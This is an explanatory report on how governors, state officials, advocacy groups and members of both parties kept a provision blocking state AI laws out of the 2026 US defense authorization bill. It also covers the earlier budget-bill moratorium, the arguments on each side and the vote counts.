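# How opponents kept a block on state AI laws out of the 2026 US defense bill

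## What was proposed, and why the defense bill was chosen

In November 2025, Republican leaders in Congress and the White House tried to stop US states from regulating artificial intelligence (AI). They planned to add a provision to the National Defense Authorization Act (NDAA) for fiscal year 2026, the yearly law that sets US defense policy. They dropped this plan in early December, after governors, state officials, advocacy groups and members of both parties objected. Neither chamber had passed a bill containing the provision, and its backers never published a text. A similar measure had already failed in July, when the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove it from a budget bill.

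Both measures were forms of preemption, in which federal law overrides state law. The Constitution's Supremacy Clause allows this by making federal law "the supreme Law of the Land". *Federal Preemption* (Adkins and Pepper, 2023), a primer for members of Congress, explains that Congress can preempt state law expressly, by writing the override into a statute, or courts can infer that Congress meant to do so. The AI proposals of 2025 were express, but it was less clear what they would put in place of state law. The Carnegie Endowment (2025), a think tank, defined AI preemption as Congress overriding state laws "with national-level standards". A moratorium, however, bars states from making or enforcing AI laws for a set number of years, whether or not federal standards replace them.

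That difference mattered because states had passed AI laws, while Congress mostly had not. State legislators introduced more than 1,000 AI bills in 2025, according to *GOP lawmakers try again to preempt state enforcement of AI laws* (Quinlan, 2025). California had passed a law requiring large developers to publish safety frameworks and file summaries of their catastrophic-risk assessments. Colorado had passed one requiring companies to take reasonable care to prevent discrimination by AI systems that make consequential decisions about people, and Texas had outlawed building AI with the intent to discriminate unlawfully.

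### The first attempt, in the budget bill

Representative Brett Guthrie of Kentucky, who chairs the House Energy and Commerce Committee, first proposed the moratorium. In May 2025 the House passed it, 215 to 214, as part of President Trump's tax and spending package, the One Big Beautiful Bill. Under the clause quoted in the Washington Examiner's *State-level AI regulation would be blocked by House-passed Trump agenda bill provision*, no state or locality would have been able to "enforce any law or regulation regulating artificial intelligence models" for ten years. The clause also covered AI systems and automated decision systems. States could still have passed such laws, but they would have had little reason to, according to a memo on the Senate Commerce Committee's website.

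Republicans were moving the package through reconciliation, a procedure that lets the Senate pass budget legislation by simple majority. The Byrd Rule keeps provisions that mainly concern something other than the budget out of such bills, so Senator Ted Cruz of Texas, chair of the Commerce Committee, rewrote the ban as a funding condition. States would have to observe a "temporary pause" to remain eligible for additional money from the federal Broadband Equity, Access, and Deployment (BEAD) grant program. The Senate parliamentarian accepted this version, according to Inside Privacy, a law-firm blog. Supporters said the condition applied only to a new sum of $500 million, while Democrats read the wording as letting the Commerce Department claw back part of the $42.45 billion already in the program, as Broadband Breakfast's *Scalise* (2025) recounted.

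Senator Marsha Blackburn, a Tennessee Republican who has made children's online safety a priority, opposed the measure from the start. She then negotiated a compromise with Cruz that cut the pause to five years and exempted state laws on child safety and on the use of people's images and likenesses. She abandoned it within a day, as Andrews reported in *US Senate abandons proposed state AI law moratorium as compromise falls through*. The exemption covered only state laws that placed no "undue or disproportionate burden" on AI, and 130 organizations warned in a letter that this test could still block the child-safety laws. According to an analysis published by the privacy professionals' association IAPP, the letter probably led Blackburn to abandon the compromise after Cruz refused to remove the wording.

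Blackburn joined Democrats in offering an amendment to strip the whole provision. The Senate adopted the amendment at 4:24 a.m. on July 1, according to the Senate Daily Press Gallery's *Tuesday, July 1, 2025* (2025). Only Thom Tillis of North Carolina voted no.

Not all 99 senators who voted to strip the measure opposed preemption. Cruz himself voted to strip it once the deal was dead. The Center for American Progress (2025), a liberal think tank that had campaigned against the moratorium, warned in November that the provision had failed because of the form the reconciliation rules forced on it, and that the vote did not mean most senators had rejected the idea. This explains part of the result, but not Blackburn's objection, which concerned the protection of children and would have applied to the same wording in any bill. Guthrie and Cruz both promised to try again.

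### Why the defense bill

For a second attempt they needed another bill that was sure to pass. The NDAA is the standard example of a must-pass bill, one that Congress is expected to finish on schedule, so members attach unrelated measures to it. When the Congressional Research Service described the process in its *Defense Primer* (2025), Congress had enacted a defense authorization for 64 fiscal years in a row. Each chamber's Armed Services Committee writes a version, which the full chamber amends and passes. The two versions must then be merged, because the Constitution requires both chambers to approve identical text.

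Traditionally, a conference committee of House and Senate members reconciles the two chambers' versions of the defense bill, and neither chamber can amend the committee's report. There was no conference committee for fiscal year 2026. After the House passed its bill on September 10 and the Senate passed its own on October 9, the leaders of the two Armed Services committees negotiated a joint text, according to the Congressional Research Service's *FY2026 NDAA* (2026). They released it around December 7. The House approved it on December 10 and the Senate a week later, without changes. The enacted law is 1,259 pages long.

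This procedure gives anyone with influence over the last round of talks a chance to add a provision without a hearing or a separate vote. Most members first see the provision when their only practical choice is to accept or reject the country's defense policy for the year. Most successful federal lawmaking on AI since the release of ChatGPT in late 2022 has come through the defense bill, according to *Latest NDAA Supports AI Safety, Innovation, and China Decoupling* (Kraus, 2026).

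The Byrd Rule also didn't apply to the NDAA, so its drafters could write a plain ban with no broadband money attached. But a simple majority might not be enough to pass it, because ending debate on the defense bill can require cloture, a vote of 60 of the 100 senators, and Republicans held 53 seats. Lima-Strong (2025), in *It's Back. Congress Gears Up for Year-End Fight Over Moratorium*, concluded that leaders would probably need a version narrow enough to win over some opponents of the first one.

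### The November push

House Majority Leader Steve Scalise of Louisiana made the plan public on Monday, November 17. When the newsletter Punchbowl News asked him about technology policy in the defense bill, he said, "We're still looking at trying to do that." Punchbowl's reporters thought it would be "a really big lift", according to their article, which the advocacy group The Tech Oversight Project reprinted in *ALERT* (2025). Little time remained, and congressional leaders generally do not want additions that lose the defense bill votes.

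Trump endorsed the idea the next day in two posts on Truth Social. Both called for "one Federal Standard instead of a patchwork of 50 State Regulatory Regimes". One promised that the standard would protect children and prevent censorship. The other warned that China would otherwise catch up, and told Congress to "Put it in the NDAA, or pass a separate Bill". During the summer fight, Trump had made no direct public statement, and Cruz had only relayed the president's support, as Duball noted in *Renewed push to preempt US state AI laws gains steam*. On November 19 the press obtained a draft executive order against state AI laws, which gave the White House another way to act if Congress refused.

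By November 20, David Sacks, the White House adviser on AI and cryptocurrency, was leading the drive with Scalise, according to Bloomberg Government's *Trump Seeks to Halt State AI Rules Vilified by Tech Industry* (2025). Cruz's part is less well documented. *Congress Could Slip a Major AI Regulation Change Into the NDAA* (Adams, 2025) cites an Axios report that Cruz and Scalise had both sought support at the Capitol for proposed wording. Cruz told reporters only that "the president is pressing forward". The effort continued through the Thanksgiving recess, and on December 2 Senate Majority Leader John Thune said the White House was still working with members of both chambers on "something that works but preserves states' rights".

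### What is known of the language

Thune's remark implies that the text was still not settled two weeks after Scalise's announcement, and other evidence supports this. At the outset, MacKenzie wrote for Americans for Responsible Innovation, a group opposed to the effort, that no text or overview of the proposal's scope or length was public (*Last-Minute AI Law Preemption May Sneak into the NDAA*). On December 4, after the attempt had failed, Broadband Breakfast still could not establish what the text would have been.

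A "flurry of proposals" was circulating in Washington on November 20, according to Axios' *Republicans ready new proposal to block state AI laws* (2025). At least one copied the language of California's new AI law, which would presumably have made that state's transparency requirements national. Another was a "limited preemption model". News reports disagreed about what the proposal contained, though each may have been right about a different draft. Bloomberg Government wrote that it would preempt "some state laws". Axios' *What Trump could do next on state AI laws* (2025) said it would override most of them without an additional federal framework. Insurance Journal's *Tech Industry Drive to Block State AI Laws Hits Wall in Congress* (2025) reported that some versions contained a narrow set of federal standards.

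Claims about the ban's length are more doubtful. Belanger (2025), in *Republicans drop Trump-ordered block on state AI laws from defense bill*, wrote that the measure would have blocked state AI laws "for a decade", but no published text supports this. The figure may have carried over from the House's budget bill, which had a ten-year term. The public record also doesn't show whether the ban would have had any time limit, whether it would have applied to laws already in force, which kinds of law it would have spared, or whether it would have included the child-safety rules that some negotiators wanted.

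### Who supported it, and their case

Meta, OpenAI, Google and the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz were among the companies that had argued for a federal standard overriding state AI rules, according to Insurance Journal. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce supported a moratorium, as did Leading the Future, a super PAC (a committee that can raise and spend unlimited sums on elections). The PAC launched in August 2025 with an announced $100 million and backing from Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, Fortune (2025) reported. Its filing for the year showed receipts of about half that, $50.3 million, according to NOTUS.

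Leading the Future's nonprofit arm, Build American AI, does not have to disclose its donors. It planned to spend at least $10 million on advertising by the spring, according to Axios' *AI industry-backed group to spend millions pushing regulation agenda* (2025). The campaign began on November 24, during the defense-bill talks, and called for what its director described to CNBC as "a uniform national approach to AI" (quoted by Gizmodo). The group has since denied opposing state laws as such. In a CNBC interview that Rep. Ted Lieu's office reposted, its co-head Josh Vlasto cited its support for New York's AI law.

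The supporters' most practical argument concerned cost. A company that offers an AI product nationally may have to satisfy 50 sets of definitions, disclosures and audits, and a small company faces the same burden as a large one. A start-up with a dozen employees cannot assign lawyers to each state, as Google can. Matt Perault, head of AI policy at Andreessen Horowitz, made the case for small firms to Marketplace (2025), and Adam Thierer used the maxim "paperwork favors the powerful" in his testimony at the House hearing *AI at a Crossroads*. If this is right, a patchwork of state laws protects the large companies those laws are supposed to restrain.

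The numbers offered for this argument are weaker than its logic. In a June 2025 letter, the U.S. Chamber of Commerce cited a survey in which 25% of small business owners said they were not using AI tools because of legal or compliance concerns. That figure measures worry and does not separate state law from federal law. The Computer & Communications Industry Association, a technology trade group, estimated that a moratorium would improve the federal budget by $600 billion between 2026 and 2035 through cheaper procurement and higher tax revenue. S&P Global (2025) reported the estimate, which assumes a ten-year pause and an AI-driven productivity boom.

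Competition with China was the proposal's only link to defense. The argument was that the country that leads in AI will gain economically and militarily, that the American lead is narrow, and that rules made in California or New York slow American developers but not Chinese ones. Perault had called the Chinese company DeepSeek's release of a strong model in early 2025 a "Sputnik moment".

Supporters of the block also objected that the largest states' laws affect people in other states. A developer typically trains one model and sells access to it everywhere. If California or New York regulates how the model is built, the developer cannot easily build a second one for Ohio, so Ohioans live under rules written by legislators they did not elect. a16z, Andreessen Horowitz's policy newsletter, said that any of four big states "could set the rules for the nation". Industry lobbyists therefore concentrated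 on California and New York.

The Constitution gives Congress the power to regulate commerce among the states. In *The Commerce Clause in the Age of AI*, Perault and Ramaswamy (2025) proposed that Congress govern the national AI market and that states police harmful uses within their borders. The R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, cited railroads, aviation and the internet as precedents, because Congress displaced conflicting state laws to some degree as each developed.

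Even critics accept that Congress has the authority to preempt state AI laws. Travis Hall of the Center for Democracy and Technology, a digital-rights group, told reporters this was not in dispute, according to Government Technology's *White House Continues Push for AI Regulations Ban*. But the precedents support something narrower than the summer moratorium. When Congress deregulated the airlines in 1978, it preempted state laws on "rates, routes, or services", and the Institute for Law & AI pointed out that a ban on all state regulation of airplanes would have been out of the question. Perault and Ramaswamy's own division also implies a narrower ban, because it would leave states free to act against harmful uses of AI. The summer text would have suspended, among other things, state laws letting victims of AI-generated sexual images sue.

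Some Republicans defended a moratorium as a way to make Congress act. Representative Jay Obernolte of California thought a pause would give Congress room to work out its own rules. Senator Todd Young of Indiana called it a "hand-forcing mechanism", though he apparently wanted it to last only until the end of Trump's term. Punchbowl had also found some Democrats interested in a federal AI law that preempted the states, but they wanted the federal standard first. Several conservative Republicans told its reporters the same.

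## The governors, state officials and outside groups that objected

Objections from outside Congress began within two days of Scalise's announcement. About 250 organizations wrote to congressional leaders on November 19, followed by 280 state legislators on November 24 and 36 attorneys general on November 25. Three Republican governors also spoke out against the plan, even though a Republican president had endorsed it. Some opponents wanted no federal override of state AI law at all, while others might have accepted one that came with adequate federal rules.

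### Governors

Ron DeSantis of Florida was the bluntest of the three. In a November post on X, he called the plan "a subsidy to Big Tech" that "lets technology companies run wild" (StateScoop, *State AI law moratorium omitted from 2026 defense bill*). He said it would keep states from guarding against online censorship of political speech, applications that prey on children, violations of intellectual property rights, and data centers' demands on power and water. "Sneaking it into the defense bill is an insult to voters," he wrote (quoted in Nusca, 2025, *Top Republicans reject Trump proposal to ban state AI regulation*). He also objected that Congress wanted to block state rules without a "coherent regulatory scheme" of its own (Axios, 2025, *States defiant in face of Trump's AI executive order*), so it is unclear whether he would have accepted preemption if Congress had written such a scheme.

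On December 4 DeSantis proposed an "AI Bill of Rights" for Florida. Scalise had given up on putting the block in the defense bill two days earlier, so the proposal did not affect that decision, but it shows which powers DeSantis wanted Florida to keep. Under the proposal, described in the Office of the Governor of Florida's *Governor Ron DeSantis Announces Proposal for Citizen Bill of Rights* (2025), companies would have to tell consumers when they were dealing with an AI. Parents could read their children's conversations with a chatbot, limit the hours of use and receive a warning about worrying behavior. Insurers could not deny a claim based on AI alone, and nobody could offer AI as a licensed therapist. A companion proposal would let local governments refuse data centers and stop utilities from charging residents more to support them.

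Megan Garcia, whose son Sewell Setzer killed himself at 14 after using a Character.AI chatbot, spoke at the same event. She says the chatbot engaged him in sexual role-play and encouraged him to "come home". DeSantis told the audience that a ten-year moratorium amounted to "putting every state in handcuffs", according to Florida Phoenix's *‘Age of darkness and deceit’* (2025). He apparently assumed the moratorium would last as long as the one in the summer's House bill.

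DeSantis may also have had political reasons. Joshua Gellers, a political scientist at the University of North Florida, suggested in Bloomberg Government's *Data Centers Divide Florida Republicans and Trump Administration* (2026) that the governor might want some distance from Trump before a future campaign. Gellers added that regulating data centers was popular with Floridians anyway.

Spencer Cox of Utah took a narrower position. He argued for state authority in NPR's *Utah Gov. Spencer Cox says states should retain power to regulate AI* (2025), broadcast on November 28, and again at a state AI summit on December 2. KPCW's *‘States must act’* (2025) reported that he told technology executives at the summit that government should not tell them how to develop AI, but that if they used it to give his child a sexualized chatbot, "then it's my business and it's the government's business". He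 said he would prefer a Congress that could pass a law, but that without one "the states must act". His position is close to the division of powers that Perault and Ramaswamy had proposed from the industry's side. A bill along those lines might have won Cox over, but it would not have satisfied the defenders of California's law on how large developers manage risk.

Governor Sarah Huckabee Sanders of Arkansas had helped lead the opposition over the summer. In June she told the Daily Signal that states "simply cannot wait 10 years" to ban AI-generated child pornography (Adams, 2025, *Sarah Sanders Joins Conservative Critics of AI Provision in GOP Budget Bill*). She also led a group of 17 Republican governors who wrote to Thune and House Speaker Mike Johnson opposing the moratorium (Office of the Governor of Arkansas, *Sanders Leads Republican Governors to Call on Congress*).

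At first she was just as firm in November. "Drop the preemption plan now and protect our kids and communities," she wrote in another post that Nusca quoted. But when the Daily Signal asked about the revived ban for a December 2 article, her office replied that she "supports President Trump's leadership to unleash American AI dominance" and looked forward to working with the administration to win the race against China and protect Americans, Adams reported. The reply did not mention the states' right to regulate, which she had defended in June, but it did not endorse preemption either. She seems to have softened her tone without formally changing her position.

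The Democratic governors Tony Evers of Wisconsin and Gavin Newsom of California made their statements only after leaders had dropped the plan. Evers (2025) wrote to Trump on December 11, copying the leaders of both chambers, and urged him and congressional Republicans to abandon "any efforts to preempt, punish, or undermine states" over AI. Newsom's statement that day, *Trump's AI executive order advances corruption, not innovation* (Office of the Governor of California, 2025), was about the president's order. Among governors, Republicans gave Republican leaders the most trouble during the talks. On November 21, Axios named DeSantis and Sanders among the conservatives who would be "a tough sell".

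### Attorneys general

State attorneys general had a direct stake because they enforce many of the laws that Congress might have overridden. On November 25 the National Association of Attorneys General (2025) sent congressional leaders a letter on behalf of 36 attorneys general. Two Democrats, Jeff Jackson of North Carolina and Letitia James of New York, led the effort with two Republicans, Derek Brown of Utah and John Formella of New Hampshire.

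Accounts differ on how many attorneys general signed. Reuters' *Dozens of state attorneys general urge US Congress* (2025) gives 35 states and the District of Columbia. Connecticut's attorney general, William Tong, counted 37 signers, according to MLex's *State AI law ban would put US behind, AGs tell Congress* (2025). The press release from the National Association of Attorneys General lists 36, from 32 states, the District of Columbia, American Samoa, the Northern Mariana Islands and the US Virgin Islands. Reuters apparently counted the three territories as states.

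Louisiana's attorney general signed, although Scalise and Speaker Johnson both represent that state. The attorneys general of Florida and Arkansas did not sign, although their governors had objected. The attorneys general of Texas, Kentucky and South Dakota, the home states of Cruz, Guthrie and Thune, did not sign either.

The signers mainly argued that, because Congress had set no national standards, rushing to block state laws "risks disastrous consequences for our communities". They cited scams, "delusional generative AI outputs" that endanger mental health, and chatbots "engaging children in highly inappropriate ways", as quoted in JURIST's *Attorneys general warn against blocking state AI regulation* (2025). In the worst cases, chatbots had encouraged children and adults to harm themselves, according to the North Carolina Department of Justice's *Attorney General Jeff Jackson Leads Bipartisan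 Coalition Opposing Potential Ban* (2025).

The attorneys general cited existing state laws against AI-generated explicit material, deepfakes that mislead voters, and the use of algorithms to set rents. Twenty states had comprehensive data privacy laws, most of which let consumers opt out of high-risk automated decisions. Attorneys general can also use older statutes against unfair and deceptive business practices. They argued that narrow new laws complement those statutes and that states can respond to a new technology faster than Congress, according to the law firm Kelley Drye's summary, *State AGs Push Back (Again) Against Proposed State Law AI Ban*.

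This argument is strongest against a moratorium that sets no federal standards. Some drafts reportedly contained narrow federal standards, which the attorneys general had no way to judge. They did offer to work with Congress on "a substantive effort".

In May, 40 attorneys general signed a letter against the first moratorium, which they called "sweeping and wholly destructive", StateScoop reported. Most held their position after Trump publicly endorsed the block, with the number falling only to 36. Duball thought Trump's endorsement could bring earlier critics into line.

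The opponents did not agree on what a good federal law would look like. California Attorney General Rob Bonta wrote in a separate letter of November 21 (California Attorney General, 2025) that any federal AI law should be "a floor, not a ceiling", so that states could go further. He cited California's 32 of the top 50 AI companies as evidence that state regulation had not driven the industry away. He also asked Congress to keep the defense bill about defense. Colorado's attorney general, Phil Weiser, was more flexible. He did not sign the joint letter of November 25, but in *Attorney General Phil Weiser letter to Congress RE* he endorsed its closing offer to work with Congress and was willing to accept preemption under a robust federal framework.

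Bonta's federal minimum would not have solved the problem that companies complained of, because every state could add to it and developers would still have to check 50 sets of rules. Weiser's position left more room for compromise, but it depended on Congress writing substantial rules first.

### State legislators

The state legislators' letter came out a day before the attorneys general's. It had 280 signers at first, according to MLex's *280 US state lawmakers say Congress shouldn't preempt their AI laws* (2025), and later more than 290. The original signers were 176 Democrats, 103 Republicans and one independent, from 43 states, MacKenzie reported in *290 State Lawmakers Urge Opposition to AI Law Preemption in the NDAA*. Twelve of the Republicans were from Utah, KPCW noted.

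The signers described young people facing new risks online, scammers using AI to target the elderly, and workers and artists facing "novel challenges in an AI-driven economy". They warned that preemption could "nullify a wide range of laws that states have already adopted". Like the attorneys general, they called the states "laboratories of democracy", an old phrase for the idea that one state can try a policy before other states or Congress copy it.

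More than a third of the letter's signers were Republicans asking Republican leaders in Washington to stop, which is evidence that the objection crossed party lines. The letter is weaker evidence of what state legislators in general thought, because fewer than one in 25 of the roughly 7,400 in the United States signed it.

Americans for Responsible Innovation, the advocacy group MacKenzie wrote for, ran an online tracker of people who had spoken out against the proposal. It also published the letter and probably organized it. The group had led a similar letter in June, signed by more than 260 state legislators, and assembled another in 2026, according to StateScoop. The legislators' opposition was therefore partly the work of a professional campaign, as was the support for preemption. In announcing the letter, MacKenzie called the group a nonprofit engaged in "policy advocacy in the public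 interest" and did not name its donors.

The National Conference of State Legislatures had opposed the summer's ten-year moratorium. The Senate Commerce Committee's website lists it among the opponents, along with consumer groups, unions and the attorneys general's association.

### Advocacy groups, unions and conservatives

Civil-society organizations sent the earliest of the large letters. Demand Progress, a progressive advocacy group and one of the roughly 250 signers, published it as *Opposition to Federal Preemption of State AI Laws within the NDAA* (2025). The signers addressed it to the leaders of both chambers and to the senior members of the two Armed Services committees, who were negotiating the defense bill.

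Child-safety groups such as Common Sense Media, Fairplay, ParentsTogether Action and Mothers Against Media Addiction were prominent among the signers. Foundations that bereaved parents had set up in their children's names were too, including the Alexander Neville Foundation and David's Legacy Foundation. The Service Employees International Union, the Communications Workers of America and the actors' union SAG-AFTRA also signed, along with a few religious bodies, including the media ministry of the United Church of Christ. Encode AI and the Alliance for Secure AI represented people worried about the dangers of advanced AI systems. The possible harms the signers listed ranged from rent-setting and biased health care decisions to cyberattacks on infrastructure and the production of biological weapons.

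Some of their claims went too far. They wrote that under preemption a company that deliberately designed a harmful algorithm "would be unaccountable to lawmakers and the public", although they had no text to base this on. Their next sentence implied that general laws, such as those on negligence and discrimination, would still apply, since it warned that regulators would struggle to get the information they need to enforce them. This second warning is more credible. A state can keep its discrimination law and still be unable to use it against a hiring algorithm if it can no longer make the company explain how the algorithm works.

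Unions also campaigned separately. The AFL-CIO (2025), the largest federation of US unions, wrote to members of Congress on November 20 that employers were using AI in ways that cut jobs and undermined workers' rights. In another labor letter, dated December 3 and published by Americans for Responsible Innovation (2025), the signers asked leaders to keep preemption out of the defense bill and "any other must-pass bills". Scalise had said the day before that Republicans were looking for another place to put preemption.

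Most of the organizations on the November 19 list lean left, and Republican leaders were used to ignoring many of them. Opponents on the right were harder to dismiss. Steve Bannon, Trump's former chief strategist, attacked preemption on his podcast, *War Room*, which many of the president's supporters follow. Bannon and the unions, who agreed on little else, both presented the plan as a favor to large technology companies.

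### What the polls measured

Opponents said the public was on their side. The civil-society groups cited a Gallup survey in which, by their account, 80 percent of Americans wanted "to maintain rules for AI and data security". That is evidence of support for regulation, but not of a preference for state rules over federal ones, since a supporter of a single federal standard could have given the same answer.

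Evers cited a more relevant result, that Americans opposed new federal preemption of state AI regulations by three to one. He called the source only "a recent poll" and didn't give the sponsor, the sample or the wording of the question. The wording could matter a great deal, because people may well react differently to a question about stopping states from protecting residents than to one about replacing 50 sets of rules with a single national one. Evers's figure is consistent with the bipartisan opposition among state officials, but it is weak evidence of how the public would have judged a specific bill.

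### Would an exemption for children have been enough?

Nearly every group mentioned children. But Trump had promised that a federal standard would protect children, and some Republicans sought a compromise that would spare state child-protection laws, according to Belanger. Whether this should have reassured the objectors depends on the law in question.

In his letter to Trump, Evers defended 2023 Wisconsin Act 224, which extended the state's ban on child pornography to images generated with AI, making it a crime to produce, distribute, receive or possess them. He warned that preemption could "reopen the door for bad actors" whose conduct the state had criminalized. For this law the fear was probably exaggerated, because even the House's summer moratorium, the broadest version on record, had an exception for laws that carry criminal penalties. That exception is presumably why the Senate Commerce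 Committee's website specified civil laws on political deepfakes when it listed the laws at risk. An exemption for child safety would also have protected the Wisconsin law.

Laws on chatbots would have fit less clearly under an exemption for "child safety." California's SB 243 requires reporting when users discuss self-harm, according to the Daily Journal's *California pushes back as Congress tries to preempt state AI law*. The duty falls on companies that have done nothing criminal, and adults discuss self-harm with chatbots too. Whether the exemption covered such a law would have depended on its exact wording, and a dispute over wording had already ended the summer's compromise between Blackburn and Cruz. Under the burden test in that compromise, a company could have challenged the reporting rule. In November the attorneys general had newly stressed the danger of chatbots' conversations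 with children, so they had good reason to distrust a promised exemption that had no written text.

An exemption for children would also not have addressed the concerns of the unions or of the groups worried about rents, insurance and discrimination. Supporters gave them a more general reply in the R Street Institute's *Coalition Letter Urging Federal Preemption of Certain AI State Laws and Regulations*, which came out after the defense-bill fight. They denied that the aim was to leave AI unregulated and repeated Obernolte's point about giving Congress time, but the objectors had no assurance that Congress would use it.

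Negotiators could have offered more exemptions, but each one would have made the block less useful to the companies that wanted it. An exemption for child safety, for example, could have left chatbot developers to comply with 50 different state laws in the area where states were most eager to legislate.

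## Opponents in Congress, and why leaders gave up

Members of Congress from both parties also objected, and Republican leaders needed some of their votes to pass the defense bill.

### Republicans

Senator Josh Hawley of Missouri, a longtime critic of large technology companies, explained his opposition most fully. In a broadcast interview on December 3, quoted in The Washington Stand's *AI Regulation Moratorium Fails to Pass Senate NDAA* (2025), he said the provision would stop states from acting against deepfake pornography and from protecting children's images and communications. He said most of the states doing this work had Republican majorities and asked, "Why would we want to cut their legs out from under them?" He conceded that some states had probably passed bad rules, but thought federalism allowed for that. His description of the measure as a ban on any state regulation that touches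 AI resembles the House's summer text, though the November drafts may have been narrower.

Hawley told Fox News he agreed that Congress should create one national standard, and said it could start by banning chatbots for minors. Senator Marsha Blackburn, who had led the effort to strip the summer moratorium, also wanted a federal framework, which her spokesperson said should protect "children, consumers, creators, and conservatives". Senator Ron Johnson of Wisconsin, another opponent of the summer measure, doubted that Congress could write a good framework. "I'm not sure how often we get it right," he said, adding that the real experts on AI had vested interests and that he didn't know whether to trust their advice.

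Representative Marjorie Taylor Greene of Georgia objected on principle. In a post that Quartz dates to November 20, two days after Trump endorsed the plan, she wrote that states must keep the right to make laws on "AI and anything else" for their own benefit and that "federalism must be preserved." She had also called the summer moratorium a violation of states' rights. Quinlan noted that by November she was already at odds with Trump over foreign policy and the Jeffrey Epstein files.

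These Republicans would have been hard to win over with a single compromise. Strong federal rules for children might have satisfied Hawley and perhaps Blackburn, but those rules would not have addressed Greene's objection, and Johnson did not trust Congress to write federal rules at all.

### Democrats

Senator Brian Schatz of Hawaii, a member of the Commerce Committee, called the provision "a poison pill" on the day Scalise announced the plan. "We will block it," he wrote. The next day, at a House hearing on the risks of AI chatbots, Representative Lori Trahan of Massachusetts told Republicans that she could not reconcile their concern for children with their leaders' effort to ban state rules. "Let's just say in public what you are pushing in private," she said, according to Common Dreams, a progressive news site.

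On November 20, Massachusetts senators Markey and Warren (2025) wrote to ask their Democratic colleagues to oppose any version of the defense bill that included the moratorium, which they called a "multi-year holiday from state oversight" for large technology companies. Only they signed the letter, but it was more specific than most of the others about how to stop the measure. They wrote that "Democrats have direct control over whether the AI moratorium is enacted into law."

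The Congressional Progressive Caucus (2025), a group of left-wing Democrats, surveyed its members and adopted a formal position against adding preemption to the bill. It reported that a supermajority had voted for the position but did not give the count. It called state laws "the only recourse" consumers had against harm from AI, overlooking federal consumer-protection and discrimination law.

On November 26, 81 House Democrats led by Representative Doris Matsui of California sent the largest congressional letter to the leaders of both chambers. The signers, who included the District of Columbia's nonvoting delegate, were more than a third of the party's members in the House. They objected to both the defense-bill provision and the executive order that the White House was reportedly preparing. They also noted that Anthropic had endorsed California's new law on advanced AI models, and that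 OpenAI and Meta had praised it. OpenAI and Meta were among the companies that wanted Congress to override state laws.

Nine House Democrats, led by Deborah Ross of North Carolina, sent a separate letter on December 3 about women and children. They wrote that sexual deepfakes overwhelmingly depict women and girls, that stalkers use AI to track victims, and that survivors of domestic violence may confide in chatbots that do not keep their information private. They cited a North Dakota law against using AI-powered robots to stalk or harass people. Scalise had given up on adding a moratorium to the defense bill the day before, so the letter cannot have affected his decision. The signers also opposed adding one to any other unrelated bill.

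### The votes leaders needed

Leaders needed 60 votes for cloture and had 53 Republican senators, so they needed at least seven votes from Democrats or the independents who caucus with them, plus one more for each Republican they lost. Without Hawley, Blackburn and Johnson, they would have needed ten. They could have needed twelve, because Republicans Mike Lee of Utah and Rand Paul of Kentucky voted against the final defense bill even though it contained no AI preemption.

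The House requires only a majority, but the Republican margin there was thinner. A party-line House vote on December 10, recorded in the Congressional Record (2025), implies that the chamber had 220 Republicans and 213 Democrats. If every member voted and all the Democrats were opposed, Republicans could win with three defections but would lose with four.

The last column of the table shows leaders' margin in each vote on the final bill, measured as the number of supporters who could have switched sides without changing the result.

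| Vote in December 2025 | For | Against | Votes needed | Supporters to spare |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| House, rule for debate (December 10) | 215 | 211 | 214 | 1 |
| House, passage (December 10) | 312 | 112 | 213 | 99 |
| Senate, cloture (December 15) | 76 | 20 | 60 | 16 |
| Senate, passage (December 17) | 77 | 20 | 49 | 28 |

The tightest vote was on the rule, the resolution that sets the terms for House debate. All the Democrats who voted opposed it, including those who later supported the bill. Fox News (2025) reported that the rule passed only after four Republicans, including Greene, switched from no to yes. If two of the four had refused, the rule would have failed on a tied vote. According to CBS News' *House passes NDAA, $900 billion defense policy bill, in 312-112 vote*, a procedural vote that should have taken five minutes lasted an hour. The conservative holdouts were unhappy about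 aid to Ukraine and the omission of a ban on a central bank digital currency. AI preemption would have given Greene another reason to vote no.

The bill itself needed Democratic votes to pass. Eighteen Republicans voted against it, so at most 202 Republicans supported it, at least 11 short of a majority of those voting. At least 110 Democrats voted for it. In September, the House had passed its own version by only 231 to 196. Adam Smith of Washington, the senior Democrat on the Armed Services Committee, voted against that version, according to the committee's Democrats. He supported the final bill and told the House that negotiators had removed items Republicans wanted. "We got those out because we wanted a bipartisan product," he said. He did not say whether AI preemption was one of those items.

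The Senate numbers are harder to interpret. The Senate pages of the Congressional Record (2025) show that 49 Republicans and 28 Democrats and independents voted to pass the bill. Markey, Warren and Schatz all voted no, although the bill contained no moratorium. They might have opposed it anyway, so their threat may not have put any votes at risk. The votes that mattered were those of Democrats who normally supported defense bills.

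For cloture to fail, 17 supporters would have had to switch. Even if Hawley, Blackburn and Johnson, who all voted for passage, had turned against cloture because of the AI provision, opponents would still have needed 14 more senators, about half of the Democrats and independents who voted for the bill. Democrats had risked little in July by voting to strip the moratorium from a budget bill they already opposed. Blocking a defense bill that included a pay raise for the troops would have been much harder to defend. Markey and Warren were right that Democrats had enough votes to stop the measure, but it is far from certain that enough of them would have voted to block the bill.

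### Resistance from the armed services committees

The provision also had to get past the people negotiating the bill. The most important objection came from Representative Mike Rogers of Alabama, the Republican chair of the House Armed Services Committee. "I'm going to be opposed to that," he told Politico, as quoted in the Washington Examiner's *AI regulation ban eludes White House despite defense bill push*. He said Congress historically adds outside measures to the defense bill "when the four corners of the committees of jurisdiction agree to it", and he understood that they had not.

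The four corners are the senior Republican and the senior Democrat on the relevant committee in each chamber. For AI preemption, that mainly meant the two commerce committees, chaired by Guthrie and Cruz. Both wanted preemption, but under the custom Rogers described, either committee's senior Democrat could keep it out. Rogers's objection was procedural, and he did not say whether he thought states should regulate AI. But because he insisted on the custom, Democratic opposition counted for more than it would have in a simple vote.

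Senator Jack Reed of Rhode Island, the senior Democrat on the Senate Armed Services Committee, opposed the moratorium because he considered it a giveaway to large technology companies and thought it wrongly reduced states' rights. He told Semafor that he would "absolutely" seek to keep it out of the defense bill, though he expected the question to go to party leaders. An unnamed person familiar with the talks told Semafor that the moratorium was a "red line" for Democrats. Reed's public position makes that claim credible, but it doesn't show that Democrats had agreed to block the whole bill over the moratorium.

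The committee's Republican chair, Roger Wicker of Mississippi, did not publicly take a side. He said on November 20 that he had not "been focusing on" the issue, according to Government Technology.

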